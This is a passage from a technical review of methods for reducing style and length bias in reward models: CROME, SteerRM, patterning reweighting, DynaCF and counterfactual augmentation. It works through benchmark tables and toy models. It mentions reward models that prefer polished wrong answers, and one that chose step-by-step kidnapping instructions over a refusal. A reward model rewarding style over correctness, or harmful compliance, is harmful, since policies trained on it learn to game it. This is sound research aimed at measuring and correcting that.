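The argument fails if the bonus depends on relevance. Consider a reward model that gives every off-topic answer a score of 0, and every on-topic answer 4 points for being correct and 2 for being formatted. Under the prompt about Australia, two answers to 17 × 6 both score 0, so the tie loss is already at its minimum and does nothing to reduce the bonus. Under the original prompt, the formatted answer still gets its 2 extra points. Srivastava and colleagues similarly say that a reward model learns from these ties to reward bullet points "only if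 the content of the answer is relevant to the query". But nearly every answer is relevant during reinforcement learning, so this restriction would offer little protection.

Experiments would have to show which of the two solutions a network finds. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reward models make little use of the prompt, so the ties can change a lot early in training. Training on the ties can make the prompt matter more by removing the style bonus, or merely by teaching the network to check relevance first.

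### Accuracy on RewardBench

Srivastava and colleagues trained plain, RRM and CROME reward models from Gemma 2 9B on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Type | Method | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Plain | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| | RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
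| | CROME | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Bradley–Terry | Plain | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| | RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| | CROME | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

CROME has the best average among both the pairwise and the Bradley–Terry models, and its lead is much larger than the variation between runs. Safety accounts for more than half of its lead over RRM among the pairwise models. Among the Bradley–Terry models, CROME leads RRM only because of Safety, and it averages 85.9% over the other three sections, compared with 86.9% for RRM. It trails RRM by 3.3 points on Chat Hard, which is also well outside the variation between runs. With two other base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 2B, CROME again has the best average, but with Qwen it trails RRM on Chat Hard in both the pairwise and Bradley–Terry versions.

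The training data matters too, because a better dataset leaves less for the oracle to add. With 20,000 prompts from the Skywork collection, the plain model averaged 85.4% over the four sections, RRM 88.6% and CROME 90.4%. CROME led RRM in every section, by the most in Reasoning (3.3 points), but its overall lead was only 1.8 points.

RewardBench 2 gives a more detailed breakdown. Focus tests whether an answer stays on the user's question.

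| Method | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.0% | 58.7% | 33.8% | 63.9% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 77.9% |
| RRM | 62.0% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 66.1% | 57.3% | 75.2% | 79.9% |
| CROME | 63.6% | 65.3% | 31.9% | 61.8% | 66.7% | 73.9% | 81.9% |

The largest change is in Focus, where both methods gain more than 15 points over the plain model. Both use answers to other prompts, so this gain is expected. CROME also improves on factuality, by 6.5 points over the plain model and 9.5 over RRM. The errors that the oracle deliberately introduces are a likely cause, since RRM has no pairs with such errors and scored below the plain model on factuality.

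CROME scores below the plain model by only four questions out of 183 in maths and three out of 160 in precise instructions. It trails RRM by eight and nine questions in the same sections. These differences are too small to show that CROME does harm, but they do show that its gain in factuality didn't carry over to checking calculations. Without the Safety section, CROME and RRM both average 62.9%.

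### When the correct answer is shorter

Srivastava and colleagues tested length bias on the RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer is shorter than the wrong one by at least a set number of tokens.

| Minimum difference | Pairs | Plain | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1,105 | 65.3% | 68.6% | 83.1% |
| 50 tokens | 970 | 64.4% | 68.0% | 83.2% |
| 100 tokens | 761 | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

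On the subsets where the correct answer is shorter, CROME leads RRM by more than 14 points, a wider margin than on any single section of RewardBench, and its accuracy doesn't fall as the difference in length grows. But several hundred RewardBench prompts ask for something harmful, and the correct answer to those is usually a short refusal. In one printed example, a request for help planning a kidnapping, the plain model and RRM picked step-by-step instructions over a one-line refusal. An unknown share of CROME's lead on these subsets therefore repeats its gain on the Safety section. Accuracy on the non-safety pairs would separate the two, but the researchers don't report it, nor do they report results for pairs where the correct answer is longer.

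### Choosing and training with CROME

The DPO experiment is better evidence of how the reward model compares on-topic answers. In each of three rounds, Gemma 2 9B wrote four answers per prompt, then trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
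| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| CROME | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

CROME has the best length-controlled win rate, 3.7 points above RRM, though its raw win rate is 1.1 points lower. Its answers are only 4% shorter than those of the model trained with the plain reward model. If CROME had removed most of a strong length bias, a larger reduction would be expected, like the 29% that Liu and colleagues got with RRM. The small difference would also be expected if the ties had made the length bonus conditional on relevance, although longer answers may also have been better. The lengths do rule out a strong aversion to long answers.

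RRM made answers much shorter in the original study but slightly longer here, so such findings may not transfer reliably. The two studies used different preference data and DPO settings, and neither study isolates the cause of the discrepancy.

Best-of-N selection also favoured CROME. Gemma 2 9B answered all 2,985 RewardBench prompts N times, each pairwise reward model picked one answer, and GPT-4 compared the picks under instructions to put content ahead of style and length. With N = 4, CROME's pick won 28.1% of the comparisons with the plain model and lost 13.9%, and the rest were ties. With N = 32, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. CROME won about 67% of the decided comparisons in both cases, so the wider margin at N = 32 came from fewer ties. The results against RRM were almost identical.

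The gains were smaller on more specific tests. On school maths problems from GSM8K, the answers CROME picked were right slightly more often than those the other reward models picked, with all the accuracies between roughly 85% and 89%. On WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose with the number of candidates, N, for every reward model. It rose less with CROME, from 32.2% at N = 2 to 39.4% at N = 32, than with the plain model, from 32.8% to 42.1%. With both, about 6% of harmless prompts were refused at N = 32.

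### Which pairs do the work

Srivastava and colleagues compared the ties under unrelated prompts with two alternatives. A paraphrase tie pairs an answer with a reworded version of it. For an aligned tie, the oracle rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content but keeps the losing answer's style. The table gives the difference from RRM, in percentage points, for pairwise models on RewardBench.

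| Ties added to the content pairs | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | +0.3 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 |
| Unrelated prompt | +5.4 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | +0.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 |
| Aligned | +3.4 | +0.6 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 |
| Half unrelated, half aligned | +4.6 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 |

According to the paper's text, adding any kind of tie beats using content pairs alone, but on this benchmark the paraphrase and aligned ties do no better. The ranking is different on reWordBench, which tests reworded inputs. The content pairs produce all of the gain in Safety and nearly all of it in Reasoning. Ties under unrelated prompts add 7.7 points on Chat Hard and almost nothing elsewhere. Since Chat Hard consists mostly of answers to the wrong request, the simplest reading is that these ties teach the reward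 model to check relevance.

The comparison is unfair to paraphrase ties. Under the published prompt, the language model must paraphrase the text "while maintaining the style", so the two answers in such a tie hardly differ in style, which is the property the tie is supposed to neutralise. In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, a tie reduces the style weight only in proportion to the squared style difference between its two answers. A better test would have added or removed headings and lists.

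Aligned ties lower the Reasoning gain from 7.0 to 4.5 points, possibly because the oracle sometimes fails to turn a wrong solution into a correct one. When it fails, a right and a wrong answer get the same label. Srivastava and colleagues report that the content of such pairs often doesn't match perfectly.

### Is CROME copying its oracle?

CROME relies on a language model that can already identify much of what makes an answer good. To test how much this matters, Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemma 3 27B, a weaker open model. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, a loss of about half the lead over RRM, and accuracy on Chat Hard fell to 68.8%, below RRM's 72.0% in that comparison. On a sample of 50 prompts, about 3.6 of the five attributes listed by each model matched. Gemma therefore mostly identified what to change, so the drop probably came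 from worse rewrites or worse checking.

The researchers say the rewrites cost about $120, compared with $300 for training RRM. The $120 covers the text of 600,000 rewrites but not the calls that list attributes and verify the results. RRM's average stayed between 82.5% and 82.8% with up to 50% more training examples, so spending the money on more data for RRM didn't help.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether CROME only passes on the oracle's own judgements. When prompted to choose the better RewardBench answers directly, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 85.0% of the time, while the CROME model trained with its help was right 87.9% of the time. With Gemma 3 27B as the oracle, the figures were 83.0% and 85.2%. The researchers conclude that the CROME models outperform their oracles, and that this proves the method does more than copy preferences.

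The results are weaker evidence than that. The student also learned from 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs labeled by GPT-4, so GPT-4 was a second teacher. The plain pairwise model, trained without Gemini, already beat Gemini on Chat, and the plain Bradley–Terry model matched it on Reasoning. In Safety, where CROME gained the most, the student scored 87.0%, up from the plain model's 77.5% and very close to Gemini's 86.3%, which looks a lot like copying.

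The oracle's task was also harder in the test than when it built the pairs. Making a good answer worse is easier than deciding which of two unfamiliar answers is better, and the researchers did not give the oracle its own list of attributes or any special instructions for judging. A fairer control would train a reward model on ordinary answer pairs that the oracle had labeled at the same cost. If CROME still did better, the gain would have to come from the way its pairs isolate one attribute at a time.

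## Does less reliance on style mean better judgement of correctness?

A reward model that loses its preference for polish can get better at choosing a plain correct answer over a polished wrong one without getting better at judging correctness. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported an extreme case in *SteerRM*. They took the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for Markdown answers and for plain ones, and subtracted it whenever the model scored an answer. On RM-Bench Hard, where the wrong answer has the richer style, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%. On Normal, where the styles match, it fell from 74.9% to 54.0%, little better than guessing.

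Studies of constructed pairs rarely report scores on all three RM-Bench splits. Several methods that add no pairs do report them, and those scores are a baseline that constructed pairs would have to beat.

### Two ways to raise the Hard score

Suppose the correct answer's lead over the wrong one is a content term plus a style term. The content term varies between prompts because some errors are easier to spot than others. Let it follow a normal distribution with mean $a$ and standard deviation 1. The style term is $+b$ when the correct answer has the richer style, 0 when the styles match and $-b$ when the wrong answer has the richer style. The reward model is right whenever the lead is positive, so

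$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(a+b), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(a), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(a-b),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Toy reward model | $a$ | $b$ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.70 | 88.9% | 69.8% | 42.9% | 67.2% |
| Half the style bonus | 0.52 | 0.35 | 80.8% | 69.8% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| No style bonus | 0.52 | 0 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
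| Style bonus reversed | 0.52 | −0.70 | 42.9% | 69.8% | 88.9% | 67.2% |
| Better judgement, same style bonus | 0.72 | 0.70 | 92.2% | 76.4% | 50.8% | 73.1% |

The first row is close to the scores of real reward models. Halving the style bonus raises Hard by 14 points, and better judgement raises it by 8, but only better judgement changes Normal.

The average can also mislead, because removing the style bonus raises it by 2.6 points with no improvement in judgement. Accuracy rises more on Hard than it falls on Easy because more comparisons are close to a tie when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 90%. A small rise in the overall score is therefore weak evidence of better judgement. For example, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that debiasing ten times as strongly raised the overall RM-Bench score from 69.35% to 70.18% while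 accuracy on Easy fell.

A simple correction for length produces results close to the reversed row of the toy table. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested an existing method that uses length alone to estimate how much of a score is due to length, then subtracts that part. Applied to FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, it changed Easy from 88.4% to 59.6%, Normal from 75.7% to 74.1% and Hard from 49.8% to 80.1%, while the overall score barely changed. Because the correction ignores the answers' content, the 30-point gain on Hard can't reflect better judgement of correctness.

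Length-controlled win rates can also improve without the reward model getting better at recognising correct answers. Shinoda and colleagues had the original and the corrected reward model each choose the best and worst of five sampled answers to about 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the choices with DPO. Using the corrected reward model raised the language model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.8% to 43.1% but lowered its raw win rate from 49.7% to 47.1%.

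The Normal split isn't a perfect control either. Liu and colleagues report that in the chat portion of RM-Bench, detailed plain-text answers average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong, while the Markdown versions average 423 and 489. A reward model that only learned to prefer shorter answers could therefore gain a little on chat Normal. In maths and code, correct and wrong answers in each style are nearly the same length, so Normal scores there are a cleaner test.

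### Switching off formatting features

Subtracting the whole difference between Markdown and plain activations also removed information that the reward model needed to judge content. Sun and colleagues' main method, SteerRM, is more selective. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as the asterisks that mark bold type.

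The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and produce a plain version of each by deleting only the markup. They read 50 of the pairs and found no change in content. They then picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the Markdown versions. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets these ten features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest. The researchers used the pairs to locate the bias and did not train the reward model on them.

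Among six Llama-based reward models, one from the Tulu 3 family improved most on Hard, gaining 10.3 points while losing 5.5 on Easy and 0.2 on Normal. On average, the six models gained 7.3 points on Hard and lost 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal, with every model losing points on Normal. This is expected, because switching off features in a finished reward model can't add knowledge of facts or arithmetic.

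How well the method works depends on which features are chosen. When the researchers applied the features found on a Skywork reward model to the Tulu one, its Hard score rose by 28.4 points, nearly three times the gain from the Tulu model's own features, but its Normal score fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Choosing between the two versions by Hard score alone would have meant picking the one with worse judgement.

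### Reweighting existing pairs by their effect on a benchmark

*Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, reweights each pair in the original training data. The method has to estimate how changing each pair's weight would affect the benchmark, without retraining the model once for each of the 74,508 pairs.

1. The researchers train a reward model in the usual way.
2. They sample many slightly altered copies of it by continuing training with added noise, which keeps the copies close to the original.
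3. Across these copies, they measure how each training pair's loss $\ell_j$ varies together with the loss $\phi_i$ on each benchmark split. The estimated effect of giving pair $j$ more weight is

$$\chi_{ij} = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big),$$

where $L$ is the average training loss. If the copies that fit pair $j$ well also do well on Hard, more weight on that pair should lower the Hard loss, and $\chi_{ij}$ is negative.

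4. They choose a target $d\mu$, the desired change in the loss on each split, and solve for the smallest set of weight changes that would produce it:

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j.$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of effects and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

5. They train a new reward model with the weights $\rho_j$. If a weight is negative, they reverse the pair's label and use the weight's absolute value.

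The main target was $(2, -1, -2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard, which explicitly included a worse result on Easy. Averaged over five runs, Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and Normal from 70.6% to 69.1%, while Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. These results show a shift in style preference with a slight loss of judgement, as the overall score fell by 0.4 points.

The results by subject are more informative.

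| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

In chat, Easy and Hard ended almost equal, so on average the reward model no longer favoured either style. Yet both were almost nine points below Normal. One explanation is that style still moved individual scores, up on some prompts and down on others. Another is that it is harder to compare a one-sentence answer with a long one, whichever is correct. In code, the reward model could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of the same style, and the new weights made no difference.

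The last row of the table shows how correcting for style can damage judgement. The prompts in this category include questions such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to help. In the training data, the preferred helpful answer to such a prompt is usually much longer than the rejected refusal. The reweighting treated many of these pairs as examples of length bias. It gave 2,112 of them an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and reversed the labels of 27% of them. When the researchers held these pairs at a weight of 1, the loss on Easy in this category shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points and the loss on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5. The overall gain on Hard was as large as before.

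A finer target, with separate goals for five categories of prompt, gave 82.0% on Easy, 71.2% on Normal and 52.6% on Hard. The overall score rose by 1.7 points, but Normal rose by only 0.6, entirely because of chat, which gained 4.5 points while maths lost 1.8 and code lost 0.2. Longer wrong answers may explain part of the chat gain, but probably not most of it, because the first target shifted the reward model's scores much further against rich style in chat and gained only 1.1 points there.

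Patterning also uses the losses on RM-Bench to set the training weights and then reports accuracy on the same benchmark. The main other check is RewardBench 2, which is only partly independent because the researchers consulted it when choosing their targets. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points with the first target and by 4.3 with the finer one. The finer target's better overall score on RM-Bench may therefore reflect a closer fit to that benchmark.

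Measuring each pair's effect appears worthwhile, though it takes about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also set weights from the difference in length between the two answers, leaving pairs with extreme differences alone. In a single run, this gave 46.3% on Easy, 66.7% on Normal and 72.0% on Hard, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. The Hard score was well above the Easy score, so this baseline overcorrected, but the researchers didn't tune it, and a gentler version might have done better.

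### Down-weighting pairs that depend on style

*DynaCF* turns its measure of sensitivity to style, the change in the chosen answer's lead $m$ when fixed rules neutralise its style, into a weight for each training pair. With $K$ edited versions of the answer, the sensitivity and the weight of a pair are

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|m - m_k^{cf}\big| + \mu_{\text{flip}} \cdot (\text{share of edits with } m_k^{cf} < 0), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

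The second part of $s$ adds a penalty when an edit reverses the preference. The weight $w$ multiplies the pair's ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With the half-and-half reward model from the 17 × 6 example, the lead changes by 2, so the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1. If the reward model gave no formatting bonus, the pair would keep its full weight.

This creates a correction that weakens as the bias shrinks. In the earlier example where lists win 65.5% of the time, ordinary training settles on a list bonus of 0.64. Under DynaCF's rule, pairs in which the list won have weight $1-b$ and pairs in which it lost keep weight 1, because the chosen answer has no list to remove. The bonus then settles where

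$$b = 0.64 + \log(1-b),$$

which gives about 0.29. So the rule roughly halves the bonus in this simple case. It can't remove it, because the weights return to 1 as the bonus approaches zero, but it doesn't push the bonus below zero either.

Testing only the chosen answer has the drawback of reducing the weight of some useful pairs. If both answers are formatted, they differ in content rather than formatting, but the rule still reduces the pair's weight because it strips the formatting from only the chosen answer.

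The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, with and without the weights. On Qwen3-4B, Easy stayed nearly the same (91.3% to 91.1%), while Normal rose from 74.4% to 78.2% and Hard from 41.3% to 50.0%. The changes were smaller on the larger Qwen3-8B, where Easy went from 90.3% to 90.4%, Normal from 76.6% to 78.0% and Hard from 49.8% to 54.4%. In the main results, DynaCF is the only one of these methods that raises Normal by several points. The main results table doesn't include the spread between runs, but the patterning baseline's Normal score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five runs. If that is typical, the 3.8-point gain in Normal on Qwen3-4B is unlikely to be chance, but the 1.4-point gain on Qwen3-8B could be.

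It is less clear what kind of judgement improved. Accuracy on Qwen3-4B, averaged over the three splits, rose by 8.2 points in safety, 5.7 in chat, 1.9 in maths and 0.8 in code. Safety accounts for about half of the overall improvement, and maths and code together for about a sixth. The reward model may have got better at recognising harmful content and factual errors, but it improved little at checking calculations or programs.

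The timing of the test matters a great deal.

| When the weights are computed (Qwen3-4B) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 90.0% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| Repeatedly, at the lowest frequency tested | 90.6% | 75.2% | 44.1% |
| Throughout training | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |

Before training, the layer that turns the network's activations into a score has not learnt what to reward, so an edit may move the score a lot or a little for reasons unrelated to the bias that develops later. The weights therefore discount good pairs more or less arbitrarily and miss the ones that later teach the shortcut. All three splits fell by two to three points, which looks like the effect of losing useful data. Weights computed once after the warm-up were still harmful, presumably because the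 reward model's reliance on style kept changing.

### The one comparison with added pairs

No controlled experiment appears to report RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard scores for the same reward model trained with and without constructed pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues report no RM-Bench scores, and Wang and colleagues note that Srivastava and colleagues didn't test CROME on RM-Bench either. CROME's test on shorter correct answers resembles only the Hard part of RM-Bench.

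The closest evidence is the evaluation by Liu and colleagues, which includes both FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM and the version that Park and colleagues made from it with their OffsetBias pairs. The table below compares that version with the other methods. The last two columns convert each method's scores into the toy model's $a$ and $b$, where $a$ comes from the Normal score and $b$ is half the distance between the Easy and Hard scores on the same scale.

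| Method and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content $a$ | Style $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length correction, FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.60 → −0.30 |
| SteerRM, Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.62 |
| Patterning, first target, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.23 |
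| Patterning, finer target, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 71.2 | 42.4 → 52.6 | 0.54 → 0.56 | 0.67 → 0.43 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | 91.3 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 78.2 | 41.3 → 50.0 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.79 → 0.67 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 49.8 → 54.4 | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.60 |
| OffsetBias pairs and merging, FsfairX | 86.5 → 84.6 | 71.3 → 72.2 | 43.3 → 50.2 | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.64 → 0.51 |

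Only changes within a row are comparable, because FsfairX itself scored 49.8% on Hard in one evaluation and 43.3% in the other, a difference about as large as some of the improvements.

The OffsetBias version gained 6.9 points on Hard and 0.9 on Normal but lost 1.9 on Easy, so most of the change looks like reduced reliance on style. By subject, its accuracy rose by 10.0 points in chat and 0.9 in safety, and fell by 1.3 in maths and 1.6 in code. However, Park and colleagues made this version by merging two reward models, and the merging alone may have changed the scores.

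The patterning study also provides indirect evidence, because 8,304 of the 74,508 pairs in the Skywork data (11%) already come from OffsetBias. The ordinary reward model trained on that mixture still scored only 42.4% on Hard. The table shows the estimated average change in the loss, in thousandths, from giving a pair more weight. A negative number means the reward model would improve.

| Subject | Pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard |
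|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | All Skywork pairs | −0.1 | −8.4 | −27.2 |
| | OffsetBias pairs | +25.5 | −15.3 | −74.3 |
| Maths | All Skywork pairs | −14.3 | −8.1 | −6.3 |
| | OffsetBias pairs | +2.9 | −9.5 | −29.3 |
| Code | All Skywork pairs | −8.0 | −9.1 | −11.4 |
| | OffsetBias pairs | −3.4 | −10.4 | −19.3 |

On Hard, an OffsetBias pair helps between 1.7 and 4.7 times as much as the average pair. On Normal, it helps nearly twice as much in chat but only about 15% more in maths and code. These are estimates for small changes around one trained reward model, and nobody checked them by retraining without the OffsetBias pairs. They suggest that the pairs improve judgement somewhat, mostly on open-ended requests like those they were built from.

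### What reweighting cannot supply

Reweighting can only change how much each existing comparison counts. In the ideal ordinary pair, the winner is ahead on both content and style, a difference of $(+1,+1)$, so reducing the pair's weight removes evidence about both. Reversing its label is worse, because the pair then contributes $(-1,-1)$ and trains the model to prefer the wrong answer. A flipped pair, in which the winner is ahead on content but behind on style, contributes $(+1,-1)$. This increases the model's reliance on content and reduces its reliance on style.

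The earlier linear example shows how much this can matter. It began with a content weight of 0.68 and a style weight of 0.40. Each of these changes brings the style weight to zero:

| Change to the data | Amount, as a share of the original pairs | Content weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove ordinary pairs | 30% | 0.29 |
| Reverse the labels of ordinary pairs | 13% | 0.29 |
| Add flipped pairs | 30% | 1.08 |

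Real reweighting does less damage than this because it can target specific pairs. Skywork already contains natural flipped pairs, in which a plain answer beat a structured one, and raising their relative weight works much like adding new ones. But patterning still had to reverse the labels of 5.3% of the pairs to approach its first target and 18.1% for the finer one, which suggests the data held too few useful counterexamples. Some of the original labels may have been wrong, but many were probably right.

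Added pairs also allow finer comparisons. Two answers from different language models usually differ in dozens of ways, so even with a natural flipped pair it is hard to tell which difference decided the preference. A constructed content pair can change one step of a calculation and keep everything else the same. Normal maths tests the ability to detect this kind of change, which none of these methods improved much. Added pairs can also include ties between a formatted and a plain version of the same answer, which ordinary preference data lack because most datasets record a winner for every pair.

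It is still uncertain whether constructed pairs make reward models better at judging correctness in practice. A reward model trained on Kim and colleagues' content pairs scored near chance on most tests, and CROME's gains in factuality did not extend to maths.

Gains on Normal can be much larger than those from reweighting. The first Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its successor on the same base model, from a series trained on millions of curated preference pairs, scored 95.0% and 86.5%, according to figures that Wang and colleagues reproduce. A Qwen3 reward model of the same size in that series scored 85.7% and 70.1%, so the base model also matters. Even the Qwen3 model's 11-point gain on Normal over the first Skywork model is about three times the best gain from reweighting.

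## Do the gains hold for styles absent from the added pairs?

The added pairs contain only the styles that their builder chose or that the rewriting happened to vary, while a language model in training can adopt any style that raises its score. Results so far suggest that part of the benefit carries over to other changes in wording and presentation, mainly because the reward model gets better at judging substance. There is much less evidence that removing the bonus for one style also removes it for another. Experiments on text classifiers, where counterfactual data has been used for longer, give reasons for doubt.

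### Narrow edits in text classification

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give some reason to hope that gains carry over to unfamiliar data. They reasoned that the words an editor changes to reverse a film review's verdict are the ones that determine it. If so, damaging those words in the training data should hurt a classifier on all kinds of reviews, while damaging the other words should hurt it mainly on similar reviews. To test this, they replaced each set of words in turn with random ones and retrained. With the edited words replaced, a linear classifier lost about 11 points of accuracy on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews of businesses. With all the other words replaced, it lost about 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp. BERT, a neural network, lost 31.4 points on Yelp in the first case and 13.6 in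 the second.

A classifier that relies on the edited words therefore performs better on a new kind of review, without anyone having to list the misleading words in advance. But the quality of the edits mattered. The linear classifier got 85.6% of Yelp reviews right when trained on human edits. Edits from four automatic methods of the time gave 67.8% to 81.3%, all below the 81.9% from using more original reviews.

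*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) tested how many kinds of edit are needed, which Kaushik and colleagues had not done. In its main task, a classifier reads two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first. If the first describes two children eating pizza, an editor can make the second false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". Joshi and He sorted such edits by kind, trained on one kind at a time and tested on the others. Every training set had 1,400 examples.

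| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

Training on either of the two narrow kinds of edit raised accuracy by about 4.5 points on that edit's own test and lowered it on the other three by up to 14 points. Training on phrase replacement, a broad category that overlaps with the others, did little harm.

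The results were better on a second task, answering yes/no questions about a passage. Training on replaced words raised accuracy on all four other kinds of edit, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. Training on negation helped less and slightly lowered accuracy on two kinds. One likely reason for the better results is that only 683 of the second task's 9,427 training examples were counterfactual, so the classifier kept learning from ordinary data. This mix is closer to how developers usually train reward models.

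Adding more kinds of edit helped more than adding more examples. When Joshi and He added kinds of edit one by one and kept the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose. When they added more data with the usual mix of edits, the advantage over ordinary examples disappeared at around 2,000 examples. Stronger networks also gained less from edited data. On that other dataset, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while the better-trained RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data.

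Edits can also strengthen a shortcut. Many editors made a sentence false by inserting "not", so negation became a better clue to contradiction. On sentences that contained a negation without contradicting anything, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Freer rewriting seems to avoid some of this. Paranjape and colleagues used a search system to find passages that nearly answered a question, then had a language model write a new question for each passage. Adding these questions to the training data raised accuracy on biomedical questions from 35.9% to 42.9%, even though about a quarter of the new items they checked were faulty. Adding questions written from random passages instead lowered accuracy to 32.6%. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), training on freer machine rewrites of film reviews worked better than training on people's minimal edits on most of the unfamiliar test sets.

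### How a bonus can move from one style to another

Joshi and He explain the losses with a linear model. Any word that the editors leave alone becomes equally common under both labels, as "horror" did in the film reviews, so the classifier learns to ignore it. This helps if the word is a useless clue, but hurts if it is a number that would have determined the label in other examples. They prove that editing too few of the useful features can make a classifier perform worse than no editing at all.

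Preference pairs are less prone to this problem, because whatever two answers share cancels out of the loss. A content pair with a factual error doesn't directly lower the reward model's weight on calculation, but it can do so indirectly. Suppose that, in the linear reward model from earlier, chosen answers lead by 0.3 on both factual accuracy and correct calculation, which have a correlation of 0.3. Both get a weight of 0.46. Adding one fact-only content pair per ordinary pair raises the weight on facts to 1.27 and lowers the weight on calculation to 0.22, because the larger weight on facts now accounts for some of what calculation used to explain. This would fit CROME's results, which improved on factual questions but not on maths, though the losses in maths were too small to mean much.

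The same thing can happen between styles. Suppose lists and headings have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.3 with content, and chosen answers lead by 0.4 on content and 0.3 on each style. The amounts are again relative to the number of ordinary pairs.

| Pairs added | Amount | Content weight | List weight | Heading weight | Headings relative to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 43% |
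| Ties, lists only | 1 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 52% |
| Ties, half lists and half headings | 1 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 29% |
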